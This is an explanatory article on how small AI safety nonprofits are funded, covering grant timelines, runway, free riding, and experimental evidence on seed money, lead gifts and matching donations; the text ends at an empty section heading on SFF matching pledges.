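# Fundraising design and the financial fragility of small AI safety organizations

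## What small AI safety organizations do and how they are paid

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. It includes technical research, policy research and public campaigning. Companies, universities and governments do part of this work, and small nonprofit organizations do much of the rest. Most of these nonprofits have nothing to sell, so they depend on grants from foundations and donations from individuals, which often cover a year or less. Several AI safety groups have closed or nearly closed for lack of money. Economists have studied what makes people give for decades, and some of their findings apply directly to how a small group should ask for donations.

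### The organizations and their costs

Small AI safety organizations vary widely in size. PauseAI UK, which campaigns for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, spends about £100,000 a year on all its staff and activities, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*, a review by the group's organizer. In its first year, the group got 63 UK politicians to sign an open letter to Google DeepMind and helped organize a march of about 300 people.

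Forethought is a research group that studies how society might handle the arrival of AI far more capable than people. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gives two budgets for 2026: $4.1 million for about 13 full-time positions, or $5.1 million for about 16. Both come to a little under $320,000 per position, including program expenses and overhead as well as salary. Each extra researcher adds roughly that amount to what the group has to raise every year.

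Training programs bring new people into the field. *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* lists several that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, has supported: BlueDot's online courses, the MATS research program in Berkeley, and ML4Good's bootcamps in various countries. In-person programs have to pay for participants as well as staff. Participant expenses can include a venue, travel and stipends, all due when a course begins. Career advising organizations such as 80,000 Hours and Successif have simpler budgets, which mostly pay for advisers' time.

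### From application to bank account

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes how a grant is usually made. A staff member talks to the group, gets senior colleagues to agree that the idea deserves a closer look, and then investigates for one to three months, which takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Complex or multi-year grants usually take four to six months. Senior staff then decide within a week or two. Coefficient Giving generally recommends the grant to a partner, such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which runs its own legal checks and sends the money. In 2024 the median wait between approval and payment was 22 days for a US nonprofit and 40 days for a nonprofit elsewhere. More than 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have ended in payment.

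The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes giving by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It works in rounds, in which a panel of evaluators scores all the applications over the same few months. For the main round of 2026, the deadline was April 22, and SFF published its recommendations on September 30. Charities then typically wait about 20 business days for their money, and legal checks can add one to three months, according to SFF's general guidance (2026). Applicants can get a smaller, faster "speculation grant" in the meantime.

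Many small groups cannot take this money directly. SFF can fund companies in a few countries, but a nonprofit project needs either its own charitable status or a charity to host it, and some private foundations give only to registered charities. Setting up a charity is slow and expensive, so these groups usually use a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers money for a project without charitable status. One such sponsor, Ashgro, specializes in AI safety. According to Ashgro's *FAQs*, the project legally becomes part of Ashgro and its leader becomes an Ashgro employee. Ashgro does the accounting, legal and tax work, and typically keeps 5% to 10% of the project's revenue.

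The project also gives up some control. *How to accelerate your new EA organization*, a post by an employee of one such provider, notes that the sponsor has the final say over the project's assets under this arrangement. In a looser version, given as an example in Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025), a foundation accepts donations for an art therapy program and passes them on as a grant. The program runs itself and sends the foundation a quarterly expense report.

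In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), for example, the evaluators recommended $74,000 for Catalyze Impact, an incubator for new AI safety organizations, with Ashgro as the receiving charity. Catalyze Impact had won $40,000 of that sum as a speculation grant before the round ended. At Ashgro's usual rates, its sponsorship fee on the full amount would be between $3,700 and $7,400.

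For a new group, the fee can be worth paying. PauseAI US, a separate group with the same aim as PauseAI UK, used the grant platform Manifund as its sponsor. Its executive director, Holly Elmore, wrote in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* that the arrangement made it possible to start seeking foundation grants. Elmore was also the group's only fundraiser. The drive on Manifund raised $100,000 from twelve donations, one of them for $90,000. PauseAI US described the total as more than a third of its runway for 2025. The group then obtained its own charitable status and left Manifund to save on fees.

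### What the money may be spent on

Recipients may spend a general support grant on anything within their mission, but a restricted grant only on a stated purpose. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists both kinds from Coefficient Giving in 2026, with $22.7 million of general support and smaller sums for computing and for a public tracker of data centers. The distinction matters more to small organizations than to Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI and is no longer small.

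A group with $100,000 left from a restricted grant for a summer course cannot use it to make its October payroll unless the funder agrees to a change. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* lists further limits. The recipient of a restricted grant has to return unspent money at the end date or ask for an extension. Spending from before the start date does not count towards the grant, so a late grant cannot reimburse a group for what it spent while waiting. For most organizations other than universities, Coefficient Giving also typically caps indirect costs, such as rent and bookkeeping, at 15% of direct costs. Little of such a grant can go into an operating reserve, the unrestricted money that a group keeps to cover a gap in income.

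SFF labels every grant in its 2025 list as general support, but if the recipient is a sponsored project or a team inside a larger organization, the support is only for that project or team.

Grants also run out. BlueDot, which now makes grants as well as running courses, offers new projects seed money for six to twelve months. SFF holds one main round a year and warns past recipients that an earlier grant does not guarantee another. A group that depends on SFF therefore has to win its budget again every year from a partly new panel of evaluators. Some grants last longer. Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot three years of general support in 2025, but by then BlueDot was one of the best-known training organizations in the field.

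### Runway

Runway is the number of months an organization can operate on the cash it holds:

runway = cash ÷ (monthly spending − monthly income)

A group with $300,000 in the bank and net spending of $50,000 a month has a runway of six months. If its funder takes four months to decide and another three weeks to pay, the group has about five weeks to apply. If it applies at that deadline and is refused, it will have only a few weeks of cash left, which is not enough to wait four months for another funder's decision.

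Some funders decide faster, but their grants are smaller. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists decision times and grant sizes for several funders that take applications. The last column below shows how many months each grant size would fund the same group at $50,000 a month.

| Source of money | Time to a decision | Size of grant | Time it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot rapid grants | 5 days on average | up to $20,000 | up to 12 days |
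| Falcon Fund (on Manifund) | about a week | mostly $25,000–$150,000 | 2 weeks to 3 months |
| BlueDot seed grants | about 4 weeks | $20,000–$200,000 | 12 days to 4 months |
| Transformative AI Fund | 6–8 weeks | typically $10,000–$150,000 | 6 days to 3 months |
| SFF main round, 2026 | just over 5 months from the deadline | about $549,000 on average | about 11 months |

Only the slowest of these pays for most of a year. The SFF average is also higher than what a typical applicant receives, because a few large grants raise it and it excludes applicants who got nothing.

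In late 2025, Forethought published that it had enough money to last until mid-December 2026 on a $4.1 million annual budget. It asked for $2.4 million to sustain that budget until June 2027, but preferred to raise $3.9 million, which would also pay for a larger team. At $5.1 million a year, its existing money would run out in early October 2026, so a group that hires from its reserves has less time to find its next grant.

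A year's notice is comfortable by the standards of the field, and Forethought had experience raising money. Its Manifund proposal, *Research on how to navigate the transition*, reports $5.2 million from private donors and institutions over the previous 12 months. But a gift that would transform a tiny group makes little difference to a budget of this size. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* records that Forethought received $200,000 in February 2026 through Manifund's regranting program, in which chosen individuals give away other people's money. That amount covers about 18 days of Forethought's baseline budget.

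PauseAI UK's finances were much tighter in 2026. Its parent organization had agreed to fund it until the end of June, and it had no funding after that. Replying to a reader under the review of its first year, the organizer said donors had given about £5,000 since the post went up. At £100,000 a year, that would also cover about 18 days of spending.

### Why nobody in particular has to pay

A public good, such as clean air, benefits people whether or not they paid for it. Each person is tempted to let others pay, which economists call free riding. If enough people do this, the good does not get made, even when it is worth far more than it costs.

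A program that trains researchers for a whole field fits the description well. For example, such a program might cost $600,000 a year and send graduates to twenty research groups, each of which gains the equivalent of $50,000 from having better people to hire. The program creates $1 million of value, so it is worth running, but no single group would spend $600,000 to gain $50,000. The twenty groups could split the cost at $30,000 each, leaving each with a net gain of $20,000. But any one of them would do better still by keeping its $30,000, as long as the program could run on the other nineteen shares. Nor can an employer protect its investment by paying for particular trainees, because they are free to work elsewhere.

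The program could in principle charge its trainees, who gain a skill and perhaps a job. But in AI safety, organizations tend to pay the trainees instead. BlueDot gives people career transition grants to move into the field, which generally start at $20,000 and go up to $200,000. If the research does make AI safer, most of the benefit goes to people who have never heard of the program. Advocacy is even harder to charge for, because a law that reduces a danger protects everyone, whether or not they campaigned for it.

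That leaves donors, who can also free ride. Someone who wants AI to be safe gets the same safety whoever pays for it. If donors cared only about safety, most would give little and wait for a foundation to pay. Many people give anyway, partly because of warm glow, the satisfaction of giving itself, apart from what the gift achieves.

Donors who care only about a program's total funding respond differently to other people's gifts than donors who also enjoy giving. For example, a donor might plan to give $20,000 to bring a program's funding from $80,000 to $100,000, and then learn that a foundation has given it $10,000. A donor who cares only about the total will now give $10,000, and the program will still end up with $100,000. A donor who also enjoys giving might still give $17,000, and the program will end up with $107,000. Economists call the fall in the donor's own gift crowding out, which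 is complete in the first case and partial in the second.

Small donors in this field consider what the large ones fund. In *Forethought has room for more funding*, the first question Forethought's director answered was why other funders had not already provided the money. Coefficient Giving had endorsed the group and was recommending it to other donors. But Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient Giving's money, did not consider it a good fit, and the private donors who liked the work were not rich enough to fill the gap easily. The director was also asking for "fairly unrestricted support", which requires more trust from a donor than a grant for a named project.

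This raises the questions of how to ask for money well, given donors who are partly generous, partly strategic and watching one another, and why asking well may not be enough. Early in 2026, a new program called grantmaking.ai, housed at Manifund, offered $1 million to AI safety projects and drew 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and 33 projects received money. Some much larger funders, including the OpenAI Foundation and the Astralis Foundation, do not take applications for AI safety work at all. Money may fail to reach more groups partly because funders are short of staff. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from Coefficient Giving's AI staff, estimates that one new grantmaker there would move more than $30 million in the first year, and warns that without enough grantmakers such money usually sits in an account. The post is meant to recruit,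 which gives its writers a reason to stress the shortage. But if the claim is roughly right, a small group can send an excellent appeal to a funder with plenty of money and still run out of cash before anyone has time to read it.

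## Announcing a large first gift

A small group that cannot get a large grant in time can ask many individual donors instead. Professional fundraisers usually begin such a campaign by privately securing one or more large gifts, known as seed money or lead gifts, and then announce the amount when they turn to the public. *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* (List and Lucking-Reiley, 2002) quotes a training manual that recommends waiting to go public until donors have pledged 40% to 50% of the goal.

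Fundraisers announce large first gifts even though simple economic theory predicts that an announced gift will crowd out later ones. *The informational value of sequential fundraising* (Vesterlund 2002) describes a model by the economist Hal Varian in which announcements even lower the total, because the first donor can give little and leave the rest to others. Fundraisers may still be right to announce gifts. In a 20-hour telethon that the paper also describes, viewers gave an average of $771 an hour while local presenters read out pledges and $412 an hour while they did not. The comparison is rough because the organizers did not alternate strictly between the two methods.

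Economists have two main explanations for why an announced gift might attract others. The gift may bring a project close enough to its minimum cost that other donors can cover the rest, or it may convince them that the charity is good.

### Bringing the target within reach

The economist James Andreoni proposed the minimum-cost explanation in *Toward a Theory of Charitable Fund-Raising* (1998). His model covers projects that need a minimum amount of money before they produce anything, such as a new building.

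For example, a project might need $100, and no donor would give more than $20. If nobody else gives, a donor who gives $20 leaves the project $80 short and wastes the money, so each donor does best to give nothing. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own decision. Five donors giving $20 each is a better equilibrium, and none of them wants to withdraw because the project would then fail. But donors who expect each other to give nothing can all keep giving nothing.

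With $85 of seed money, the gap is only $15. If nobody else gives, any one donor can now complete the project for less than the $20 they would be willing to pay. Giving nothing is no longer everyone's best choice, so the zero outcome disappears. In general, it disappears when

seed money > target − the most that any one remaining donor would give

In the example, the model predicts that the campaign will reach its target if the seed exceeds $80, but can still fail completely if the seed is below that. A seed of $50 is too small because three donors would still have to act together.

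The same formula applies to larger sums. If a training program needs $300,000 to run at all and the most generous remaining donor would give $40,000, the seed has to exceed $260,000, or 87% of the target. If one of the remaining donors would give $150,000, a seed of just over half the target is enough. No single donor in the $100 example would supply the $85 seed, so the fundraiser has to find someone much richer or get several lead donors to commit together.

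In *Seeds to Succeed*, Bracha, Menietti and Vesterlund (2009) tested the role of the minimum in a laboratory. They paired up students and let each buy up to ten units for a shared account. The account paid each student 50 cents per unit. In some sessions, it paid only if the pair bought a minimum number of units. In half the sessions, the second student saw the first student's choice before deciding.

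When the minimum was eight units, pairs reached it 40% of the time if neither student could see the other's decision, and 76% if the second student could see the first gift. Average giving hardly changed, but students wasted fewer gifts on projects that failed, and their earnings rose by 27%. When the minimum was six units, seeing the first gift reduced average giving by almost one unit. Students who could not see each other's choices had often bought all six units themselves to be safe, so projects rarely failed even without an announcement.

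The experiment also found a risk in small lead gifts. When the minimum was six units and the first student bought only one, about 40% of second students did not buy enough to reach the minimum, although doing so would have earned them money. They may have found the split unfair. A rich donor who opens a campaign with a token gift could provoke the same reaction.

### Showing that the charity is good

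Vesterlund's own explanation needs no minimum. Donors often do not know whether a charity is any good, and finding out takes time and money. In Vesterlund's model, a charity is equally likely to be good or worthless. There are two donors, and the first can pay to learn which it is. Each donor's satisfaction is

√(money kept) + v × √(total given by both donors)

where v is 1 for a good charity and 0 for a worthless one.

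If the first donor learns that the charity is worthless, they give nothing, and the second donor sees this and gives nothing either. If the first donor learns that it is good, they want to convince the second donor. A moderate gift is not convincing, because a first donor who had not checked would also be willing to make one to look informed and draw in the second donor's money. A donor who has checked therefore has to give more than an uninformed donor would find worthwhile.

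The table shows rounded amounts calculated from Vesterlund's formulas for a good charity, when each donor has $700 and checking costs almost nothing.

| What the donors know | First donor gives | Second donor gives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither knows that the charity is good | $78 | $78 | $156 |
| Both know | $233 | $233 | $467 |
| Only the first knows, and the charity announces the gift | $300 | $200 | $500 |

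A good charity raises the most when only the first donor knows its quality. The first donor then gives $67 more than if both knew, to convince the second that the charity is good, and the second gives only $33 less. If checking the charity's quality costs too much, the first donor does not check, and announcing the gift makes no difference.

Andreoni's and Vesterlund's explanations both predict that seed money helps, but their other predictions differ. If Andreoni is right, seed money should matter only for projects with a minimum cost, and it should not matter who gave it. It should also stop mattering if the charity promises to refund all gifts when the campaign falls short, because donors then risk nothing by giving first. If Vesterlund is right, seed money should help even charities with no minimum cost, and a respected donor's name should help more than an anonymous gift. The effect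 should also outlast the campaign, since donors who have learned that a charity is good will still know it a year later. A refusal by a respected donor should do harm, whereas in Andreoni's model it only leaves the gap as large as before.

### The Florida experiment

List and Lucking-Reiley ran the first field test of seed money in late 1999. As John List recalls in *Using Field Experiments in the Economics of Charity* (2008), a dean at the University of Central Florida had asked for help raising money for a new environmental policy center, and provided $5,000 to start. The two economists turned the campaign into an experiment. They wrote to 3,000 households in central Florida with incomes above $70,000 and a history of giving to charity, and randomly assigned them to six groups of 500.

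Each group received a letter asking for help to buy a $3,000 computer. The letters differed only in the share of the cost that the center had already obtained (10%, 33% or 67%) and in what would happen to the gifts if the group did not raise the rest. The center told half of the groups that it would refund the gifts and the other half that it would spend them on other operating costs.

| Seed money | Refund promised | Amount still to raise | Households that gave | Average gift | Total raised |
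|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | no | $2,700 | 3.4% | $11.88 | $202 |
| 10% | yes | $2,700 | 4.0% | $18.95 | $379 |
| 33% | no | $2,000 | 6.6% | $24.39 | $805 |
| 33% | yes | $2,000 | 6.2% | $27.84 | $863 |
| 67% | no | $1,000 | 8.4% | $35.36 | $1,485 |
| 67% | yes | $1,000 | 8.0% | $44.38 | $1,775 |

The two groups with the highest seed gave $3,260 in total, which was 5.6 times the $581 given by the two groups with the lowest. More households gave, and the average gift was larger. The number of gifts above $20 rose from 13 to 69, and the number below $10 fell from 21 to 6. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

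Refunds had a much smaller effect. The three groups with a refund promise gave $3,017, which is 21% more than the $2,492 from the other three. Their average gift was larger, but they did not have more donors. One $250 gift, the largest in the experiment, accounts for almost half the difference. Without it, the refund groups would have given 11% more.

The center also kept less money from the groups with a refund promise ($1,775) than from those without one ($2,492). Only the two groups with 67% seed money reached their target, so the center had to return $1,242 to donors in the other two refund groups.

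The whole campaign brought in only 183 gifts worth $5,509, and it lost more than $1,000 after the costs of the mailing list, printing, postage and labor. First mailings to strangers often lose money, which charities hope to recover from people who give again. Raising the seed from 10% to 67% took an extra $3,400 across the two groups but brought in only an extra $2,679. A charity gains from announcing seed money that someone else provides, but it would gain nothing by relabeling its own money as a seed.

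The results do not fully fit either theory. In Andreoni's model, giving should have jumped from zero to the full amount at some level of seed money, but it rose gradually. People also gave to campaigns that ended far short of their targets. List and Lucking-Reiley suggest that donors had to guess their chances of making a difference because they did not know what others would do. The refund groups are a bigger problem for the model, because seed money should have had no effect there but multiplied giving by 4.7.

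Vesterlund's theory can explain why seed money worked even with a refund. But the letters did not name a lead donor, so households could not tell who had judged the center worth funding. At most they could infer that the university was serious about it. Vesterlund's model also includes only good and worthless charities, so it cannot explain a gradual rise unless more levels of quality are added.

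The experiment cannot show whether households gave more because the seed impressed them or because the goal was close and their money was more likely to complete the purchase. A larger seed always left a smaller gap. A $50 gift covered less than 2% of the $2,700 still needed in the groups with 10% seed money, but 5% of the $1,000 still needed in the groups with 67%. Another experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the gap at $1,000 while varying the seed and the price of the computer.

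Other experiments suggest that a charity should not expect its donations to rise fivefold. List reports that he and Daniel Rondeau sent 3,000 letters to supporters of the Sierra Club, an American environmental group. Announcing seed money raised the share of people who gave by 23% and the total given by 18%, compared with letters that mentioned none. The Florida experiment had no group without seed money, and some households may have seen 10% as a sign that the center was not trying very hard. An experiment at the Bavarian State Opera later found that an announced lead gift raised more from other donors than a match, in which a donor promises to add money in proportion to what others give.

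### Naming the Gates Foundation

In *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations to Fund Public Goods?*, Karlan and List (2020) tested whether the identity of the lead donor matters. They worked with TechnoServe, a charity that helps people in poor countries build businesses and farms. In December 2009, TechnoServe wrote to 61,466 people who had given to other charities but never to TechnoServe. Every letter offered a match of $2 for each $1 given. Half named the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation as the source of the money, and half described the donor as anonymous.

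Over the next three months, 1.06% of the people whose letters named the foundation gave something, compared with 0.84% of the others. Revenue per letter was 44 cents with the name and 31 cents without it. At those rates, naming the foundation in about 30,700 letters brought in roughly 68 extra donors and an extra $4,000. The match was the same size for both halves of the mailing, so a smaller funding gap cannot explain the difference.

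The details also fit Vesterlund's theory. The effect was about five times as large among people who had given to poverty charities that the Gates Foundation supported. In a separate survey, donors to such charities knew more about what the foundation does. The effect also lasted. Between the fourth month and the seventh year, 0.70% of the people who had seen the foundation's name gave, compared with 0.53% of the others.

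A second experiment checked that the word "anonymous" had not simply put people off. TechnoServe wrote to 51,971 of its own past donors. Of those offered the Gates match, 0.86% gave, compared with 0.47% of those offered no match.

A more direct test gave weaker evidence. In a 2020 survey, Karlan and List described TechnoServe to a sample of Americans and told some of them that the Gates Foundation was one of its largest donors. The share who rated TechnoServe as very good or excellent rose from 27% to about 35%, but the average rating on a five-point scale hardly changed. The effect of the name disappeared when people were told that the foundation had investigated TechnoServe before giving, although this should have strengthened the signal.

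In another test, on the website Charity Navigator, a list of child nutrition charities raised about twice as much per visitor when it was labeled as the Gates Foundation's picks, but the number of donors did not rise. Karlan and List prefer the explanation that the name is a sign of quality, but they do not rule out that it attracts attention or that people like to imitate celebrities.

People may also give to reciprocate an earlier donor's generosity. *Why Announce Leadership Contributions* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2001) treats this as the main rival to the quality explanation. The experiment by Bracha and colleagues gives it some support. In the sessions without a minimum, students gave about 20% more when the second student could see what the first had done, even though every student knew exactly what a gift was worth and Andreoni's model predicts no effect.

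### Grants and refusals in AI safety

A donor giving from a salary cannot investigate dozens of AI safety groups, and may not be able to judge their research anyway. Relying on a respected funder's grant is an easier way to choose. The TechnoServe results suggest that such a grant mainly influences people who already know the funder. A grant from SFF may therefore impress someone who follows AI safety closely, but it would mean little to most people who receive a leaflet from PauseAI UK. Donors who give tens of thousands of dollars to an AI safety group may also do more of their own research than people who answer a mailing with a $30 check, so the size of the effect could be quite different for them.

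In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) advises such donors on where more money could go after a round in which it expected Jaan Tallinn to distribute $34.92 million. The round used the S-Process, SFF's method for combining evaluators' opinions. Twelve evaluators each estimated how valuable additional money would be to each applicant, and Tallinn decided how much weight to give each evaluator. SFF then simulated how the same process would have distributed another $5 million or $15 million.

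METR, which tests the abilities of advanced AI models, would have received $220,000 of the extra $5 million or $1.21 million of the extra $15 million. The training program MATS would have received $90,000 or $220,000, and the research group Timaeus $100,000 or $450,000. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, would have received $780,000 of the smaller sum but only $950,000 of the larger one. The evaluators thought the first dollars would cover SecureBio's most urgent needs, while METR could still use much more money after other groups had met their most urgent needs. The figures for the larger sum are less certain because Tallinn set weights for only the first $5 million of extra money and SFF extrapolated the rest.

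In Vesterlund's model, a first gift convinces later donors because the first donor gives up money. The list is a weak signal by that standard, because SFF was not putting any more of Tallinn's money behind the additional amounts. But the same evaluators had just guided $34.92 million of his money, so they had good reason to be careful. A donor who reads an ordinary announcement that Tallinn has funded METR may conclude that METR no longer needs help. The list makes this less likely by showing that the evaluators would have given it more. SFF asked donors who made significant gifts after reading the list to get in touch, which suggests that it did not know how much money the list would bring in.

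A refusal can also affect other donors. In Vesterlund's model, it proves that the charity is worthless, because an informed first donor refuses only worthless charities. Real funders also turn down good groups for lack of money, staff or interest in a particular kind of work. A refusal should therefore worry other donors more when the funder accepts a larger share of good applicants.

For example, grantmaking.ai funded 33 of its 581 applicants. If half of the applicants were good and all 33 winners came from that half, a rejected applicant would still have a 47% chance of being good, barely less than the 50% it started with. A rejection would give other donors more reason to stay away if the funder accepted 80% of good applicants and 10% of weak ones. If half of that funder's applicants were good, a group it rejected would have only an 18% chance of being good.

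Donors often do not see a refusal and may only notice that a group is missing from a list of grants. A group could be absent from SFF's list because the evaluators had a low opinion of it, because its main grant already covered its needs, or because it never applied. SFF also left out recommendations that were both below $100,000 and below 10% of what the group had requested. For example, an $80,000 recommendation would appear on the list if the group had requested $500,000, but not if it had requested $900,000.

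A group in this position can explain the gap to potential donors itself, as Forethought's director did.

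## Matching gifts

Instead of giving outright, a lead donor can offer a match, usually up to a limit. Economists treat a match as a cut in the price of giving. If the lead donor adds m dollars for each dollar that others give, then

cost of delivering $1 to the charity = $1 ÷ (1 + m)

With a 1:1 match, a donor pays 50 cents for each dollar the charity receives. At 3:1 the price is 25 cents, and at 0.25:1 it is 80 cents.

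A match lowers the price of getting a dollar to a charity. Donors usually respond by getting more money to the charity, but they may still give less of their own. For example, a donor who wants a charity to receive $100 has to give $100 without a match. With a 1:1 match they can give $50 and let the lead donor give the rest, so the match crowds out half of their gift. If a donor instead gives $100 with or without a match, the charity receives $200. A 1:1 match leads donors to give more of their own money only if it more than doubles the amount they want the charity to receive.

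Economists measure how giving responds to its price with a price elasticity, roughly the percentage rise in the amount delivered for each 1% fall in price. Donors spend more of their own money only if the elasticity is above 1. *Comparing Charitable Fundraising Schemes* (Huck, Rasul and Shephard, 2015) cites earlier estimates from about 0.4 to 1.55, drawn from studies of tax deductions, which also make giving cheaper. Theory and tax data therefore do not settle whether a match will raise or lower other people's giving.

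### The Bavarian State Opera experiment

In a large field test published in 2007, Dean Karlan and John List compared an ordinary appeal with offers to match each dollar given with $1, $2 or $3. The match increased the share of people who gave and the amount raised per letter. Telling people how much matching money was available, from $25,000 to $100,000, made little further difference.

But the ordinary appeal did not mention a lead donor. People who received the match offer learned both that giving was cheaper and that someone rich had backed the charity, and the backing alone could have encouraged them to give. To separate the two effects, an experiment needs a third letter that announces the lead gift without using it as a match.

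Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul included such a letter in an experiment with the Bavarian State Opera in Munich, and first reported its results in 2011. In June 2006, the opera wrote to 25,000 people who had bought tickets in the past year, asking them to donate to a project that introduced disadvantaged schoolchildren to opera. An anonymous donor had provided up to €60,000, and the opera randomly varied one paragraph of the letter to describe this money in different ways or leave it out.

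The table shows the results for 22,512 individual recipients. The last column includes people who gave nothing, so it measures how much money each version raised from the public.

| What the letter offered | Share who gave | Average gift | Average received, with match | Given per letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of a lead donor | 3.7% | €74.30 | €74.30 | €2.79 |
| A €60,000 lead gift, no match | 3.5% | €132 | €132 | €4.62 |
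| 50 cents added per euro | 4.2% | €101 | €151 | €4.19 |
| €1 added per euro | 4.2% | €92.30 | €185 | €3.84 |
| €1 added per euro, only for gifts above €50 | 4.3% | €97.90 | €194 | €4.18 |
| €20 added to any gift | 4.7% | €69.20 | €89.20 | €3.27 |

Announcing the lead gift raised giving per letter by 66%, entirely through larger gifts, and the biggest donors responded most. The project was a series of small workshops with no fixed target, so the lead gift could not have raised giving by putting a minimum cost within reach. It may have convinced people that the project was good, as in Vesterlund's theory.

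Adding a 1:1 match to the announcement reduced giving per letter from €4.62 to €3.84. More people gave, but the average gift fell by 30%. New small donors cannot explain the whole fall. The match letter attracted about 155 donors, compared with 132 for the plain announcement. Even if all the money had come from 132 of those donors and none from the other 23 or so, the 132 would have given an average of €108, compared with an average of €132 without the match.

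The offer of €20 for any gift did worst among the letters that mentioned the lead donor. Hardly anyone gave just €1, which would have brought the opera €21, but many people gave exactly €20, perhaps because they took that amount as a suggestion. The €50 minimum was probably too low to help much, since many donors would have given more than that anyway.

The evidence against matching is weaker than the evidence for announcing a lead gift. Chance is unlikely to explain the 66% increase from the announcement. But if the plain announcement and the 1:1 match worked equally well, a difference in giving per letter as large as the one observed would still arise by chance about a third of the time. The fall in the average gift among people who gave is more convincing evidence against matching.

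Huck and colleagues also fitted a model of donors' preferences to the results and used it to predict how people would respond to other offers. It predicted €4.93 per letter for the plain announcement, €3.77 for a 1:1 match, €3.19 for 2:1 and €2.84 for 3:1. In their preferred version of the model, about a third of people cared only about their own gift and ignored the match, and many were drawn to round sums of €50 and €100.

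None of the other schemes they tried beat the plain announcement. Adding €20 only to gifts of at least €50 came closest, at a predicted €4.65 per letter. But the model overestimated the average gift in the actual €20 offer by more than half, so this prediction may also be too high. A lead donor who insists on a match might more safely add 50 cents for each euro above the first €50, for which the model predicts €4.48 per letter.

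These comparisons assume that the charity will get the lead donor's money either way. If the donor will give only through a match, the charity should compare the match with having no lead donor. Even the 1:1 match raised 38% more per letter than the ordinary appeal, not counting the matching money.

A year later, the opera wrote to people whom it had not approached in 2006 and announced a lead gift of €12,000. When the donor was anonymous, 1.5% of recipients gave, with an average gift of €102. When the letter identified the donor as a member of the opera's highest circle of supporters, 1.3% gave, with an average of €113. Both response rates were far below the 3.5% for the €60,000 gift, which suggests that a larger lead gift is more persuasive. But the mailings took place in different years, so other things may have changed. The test of anonymity also had only about 15 donors in each group,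 and knowing that a stranger belongs to an opera's top circle is much less informative than seeing the name of the Gates Foundation.

### Why other experiments found different effects

The Sierra Club mailing that tested seed money also tested a match. The group's British Columbia chapter sent four letters, each to 750 supporters (Rondeau and List 2008, *Matching and Challenge Gifts to Charity*). Three of the letters set a goal of $5,000 to expand an environmental education program. Of these, the letter with no lead gift raised $1,375, the letter with $2,500 already committed raised $1,620, and the letter with a 1:1 match up to $2,500 raised $1,235. The match attracted 36 donors, almost as many as the 37 for the committed gift, but they gave less.

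With so few donors, chance could explain the differences between these three totals. The match was also unusual because the club promised to return all donations if it missed the goal. With either kind of lead gift, supporters had to give $2,500 before the program could expand, and the lead donor's full $2,500 would then go towards it. A supporter's dollar therefore had the same effect in both campaigns, so the test mainly measured how people react to the wording.

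In the fourth letter, the club asked for $2,500 without mentioning that it would supply the rest, and raised only $945. Supporters faced the same gap in the campaign that announced $2,500 of seed money, so a smaller gap cannot explain why that campaign did better. This is close to the comparison missing from the Florida experiment, but it does not isolate the effect of the seed because the two letters also gave different total costs. Gifts were equally large in the $5,000 campaign that had no lead donor, so supporters may have taken the higher cost as a sign of a more valuable program.

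In a related laboratory experiment, students each divided $12 between themselves and a group fund. They knew exactly what the fund would pay them, so they could not learn anything about its quality from a lead gift. They contributed an average of $7.53 with no lead gift, $6.84 when an outside investor had already contributed, and $5.76 when the investor offered a match. Only the drop under the match was statistically significant.

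Matching did much better in an experiment in Kyrgyzstan by Maja Adena, Rustamdjan Hakimov and Steffen Huck. It covered 185,000 people with low incomes, and the match raised total giving by 37%. *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match*, a summary on Huck's website, attributes this to poor donors being much more sensitive to price. A lower price may let someone with little money make a gift they could not otherwise afford. The Munich operagoers, who spent over €400 a year on tickets, could already afford to give.

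Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of comparison group. Karlan and List compared a match with having no lead donor and found that the match raised giving. The opera data show the same effect, and the match reduced giving only relative to announcing the same money with no conditions. Telling recipients about the lead donor raised giving by €1.83 per letter, and attaching a 1:1 match to the money then lowered it by €0.78.

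The Sierra Club match is still an exception, since it raised less than an appeal with no lead donor. This may be due to chance, or the effect of a match may depend on whom a charity asks. Rondeau and List point out that Karlan and List's match increased donations only in some parts of the United States.

### Whether matches mislead donors

Some donors object that matches are dishonest. If a supporter has already decided to give a charity $100,000, calling the gift a match does not change how much the supporter gives. Someone who gives $100 may believe that the charity will receive $200 more because of them, when it will receive only $100 more. They might have given to another charity if they had known.

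The objection does not apply to every match, because some lead donors do hold back unclaimed money. They may want to see whether other people value a charity before giving it more, and a match lets them rely partly on those people's judgment. Lead donors do add a dollar for each dollar given, but this alone does not answer the objection, because donors care about what would have happened without their gift.

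Even then, a gift has no effect on the lead donor's payment if other people would have used up the match anyway. The average effect of a small gift is

extra matching money = gift × match rate × chance of reaching the deadline with matching money left × share of the leftover money that the charity would never get

For example, if a 1:1 match has a 40% chance of going partly unclaimed, and the lead donor would give half of any leftover money to the same charity the next year, a $100 gift adds an average of $20 in matching money instead of $100.

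A match is real only if the lead donor is willing to withhold any unclaimed money, without making up the difference later, and the limit is high enough that the charity might not reach it. An honest fundraiser would also tell donors where the unclaimed money will go. If the lead donor would otherwise give it to a similar charity, releasing the match mostly moves money from that charity to this one, and a donor who thinks the two are equally good gains little by releasing it.

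The opera results suggest that a charity whose lead gift is certain loses nothing by saying so, and may well raise more by announcing the money as a gift than by offering it as a match.

### How SFF's matching pledges work

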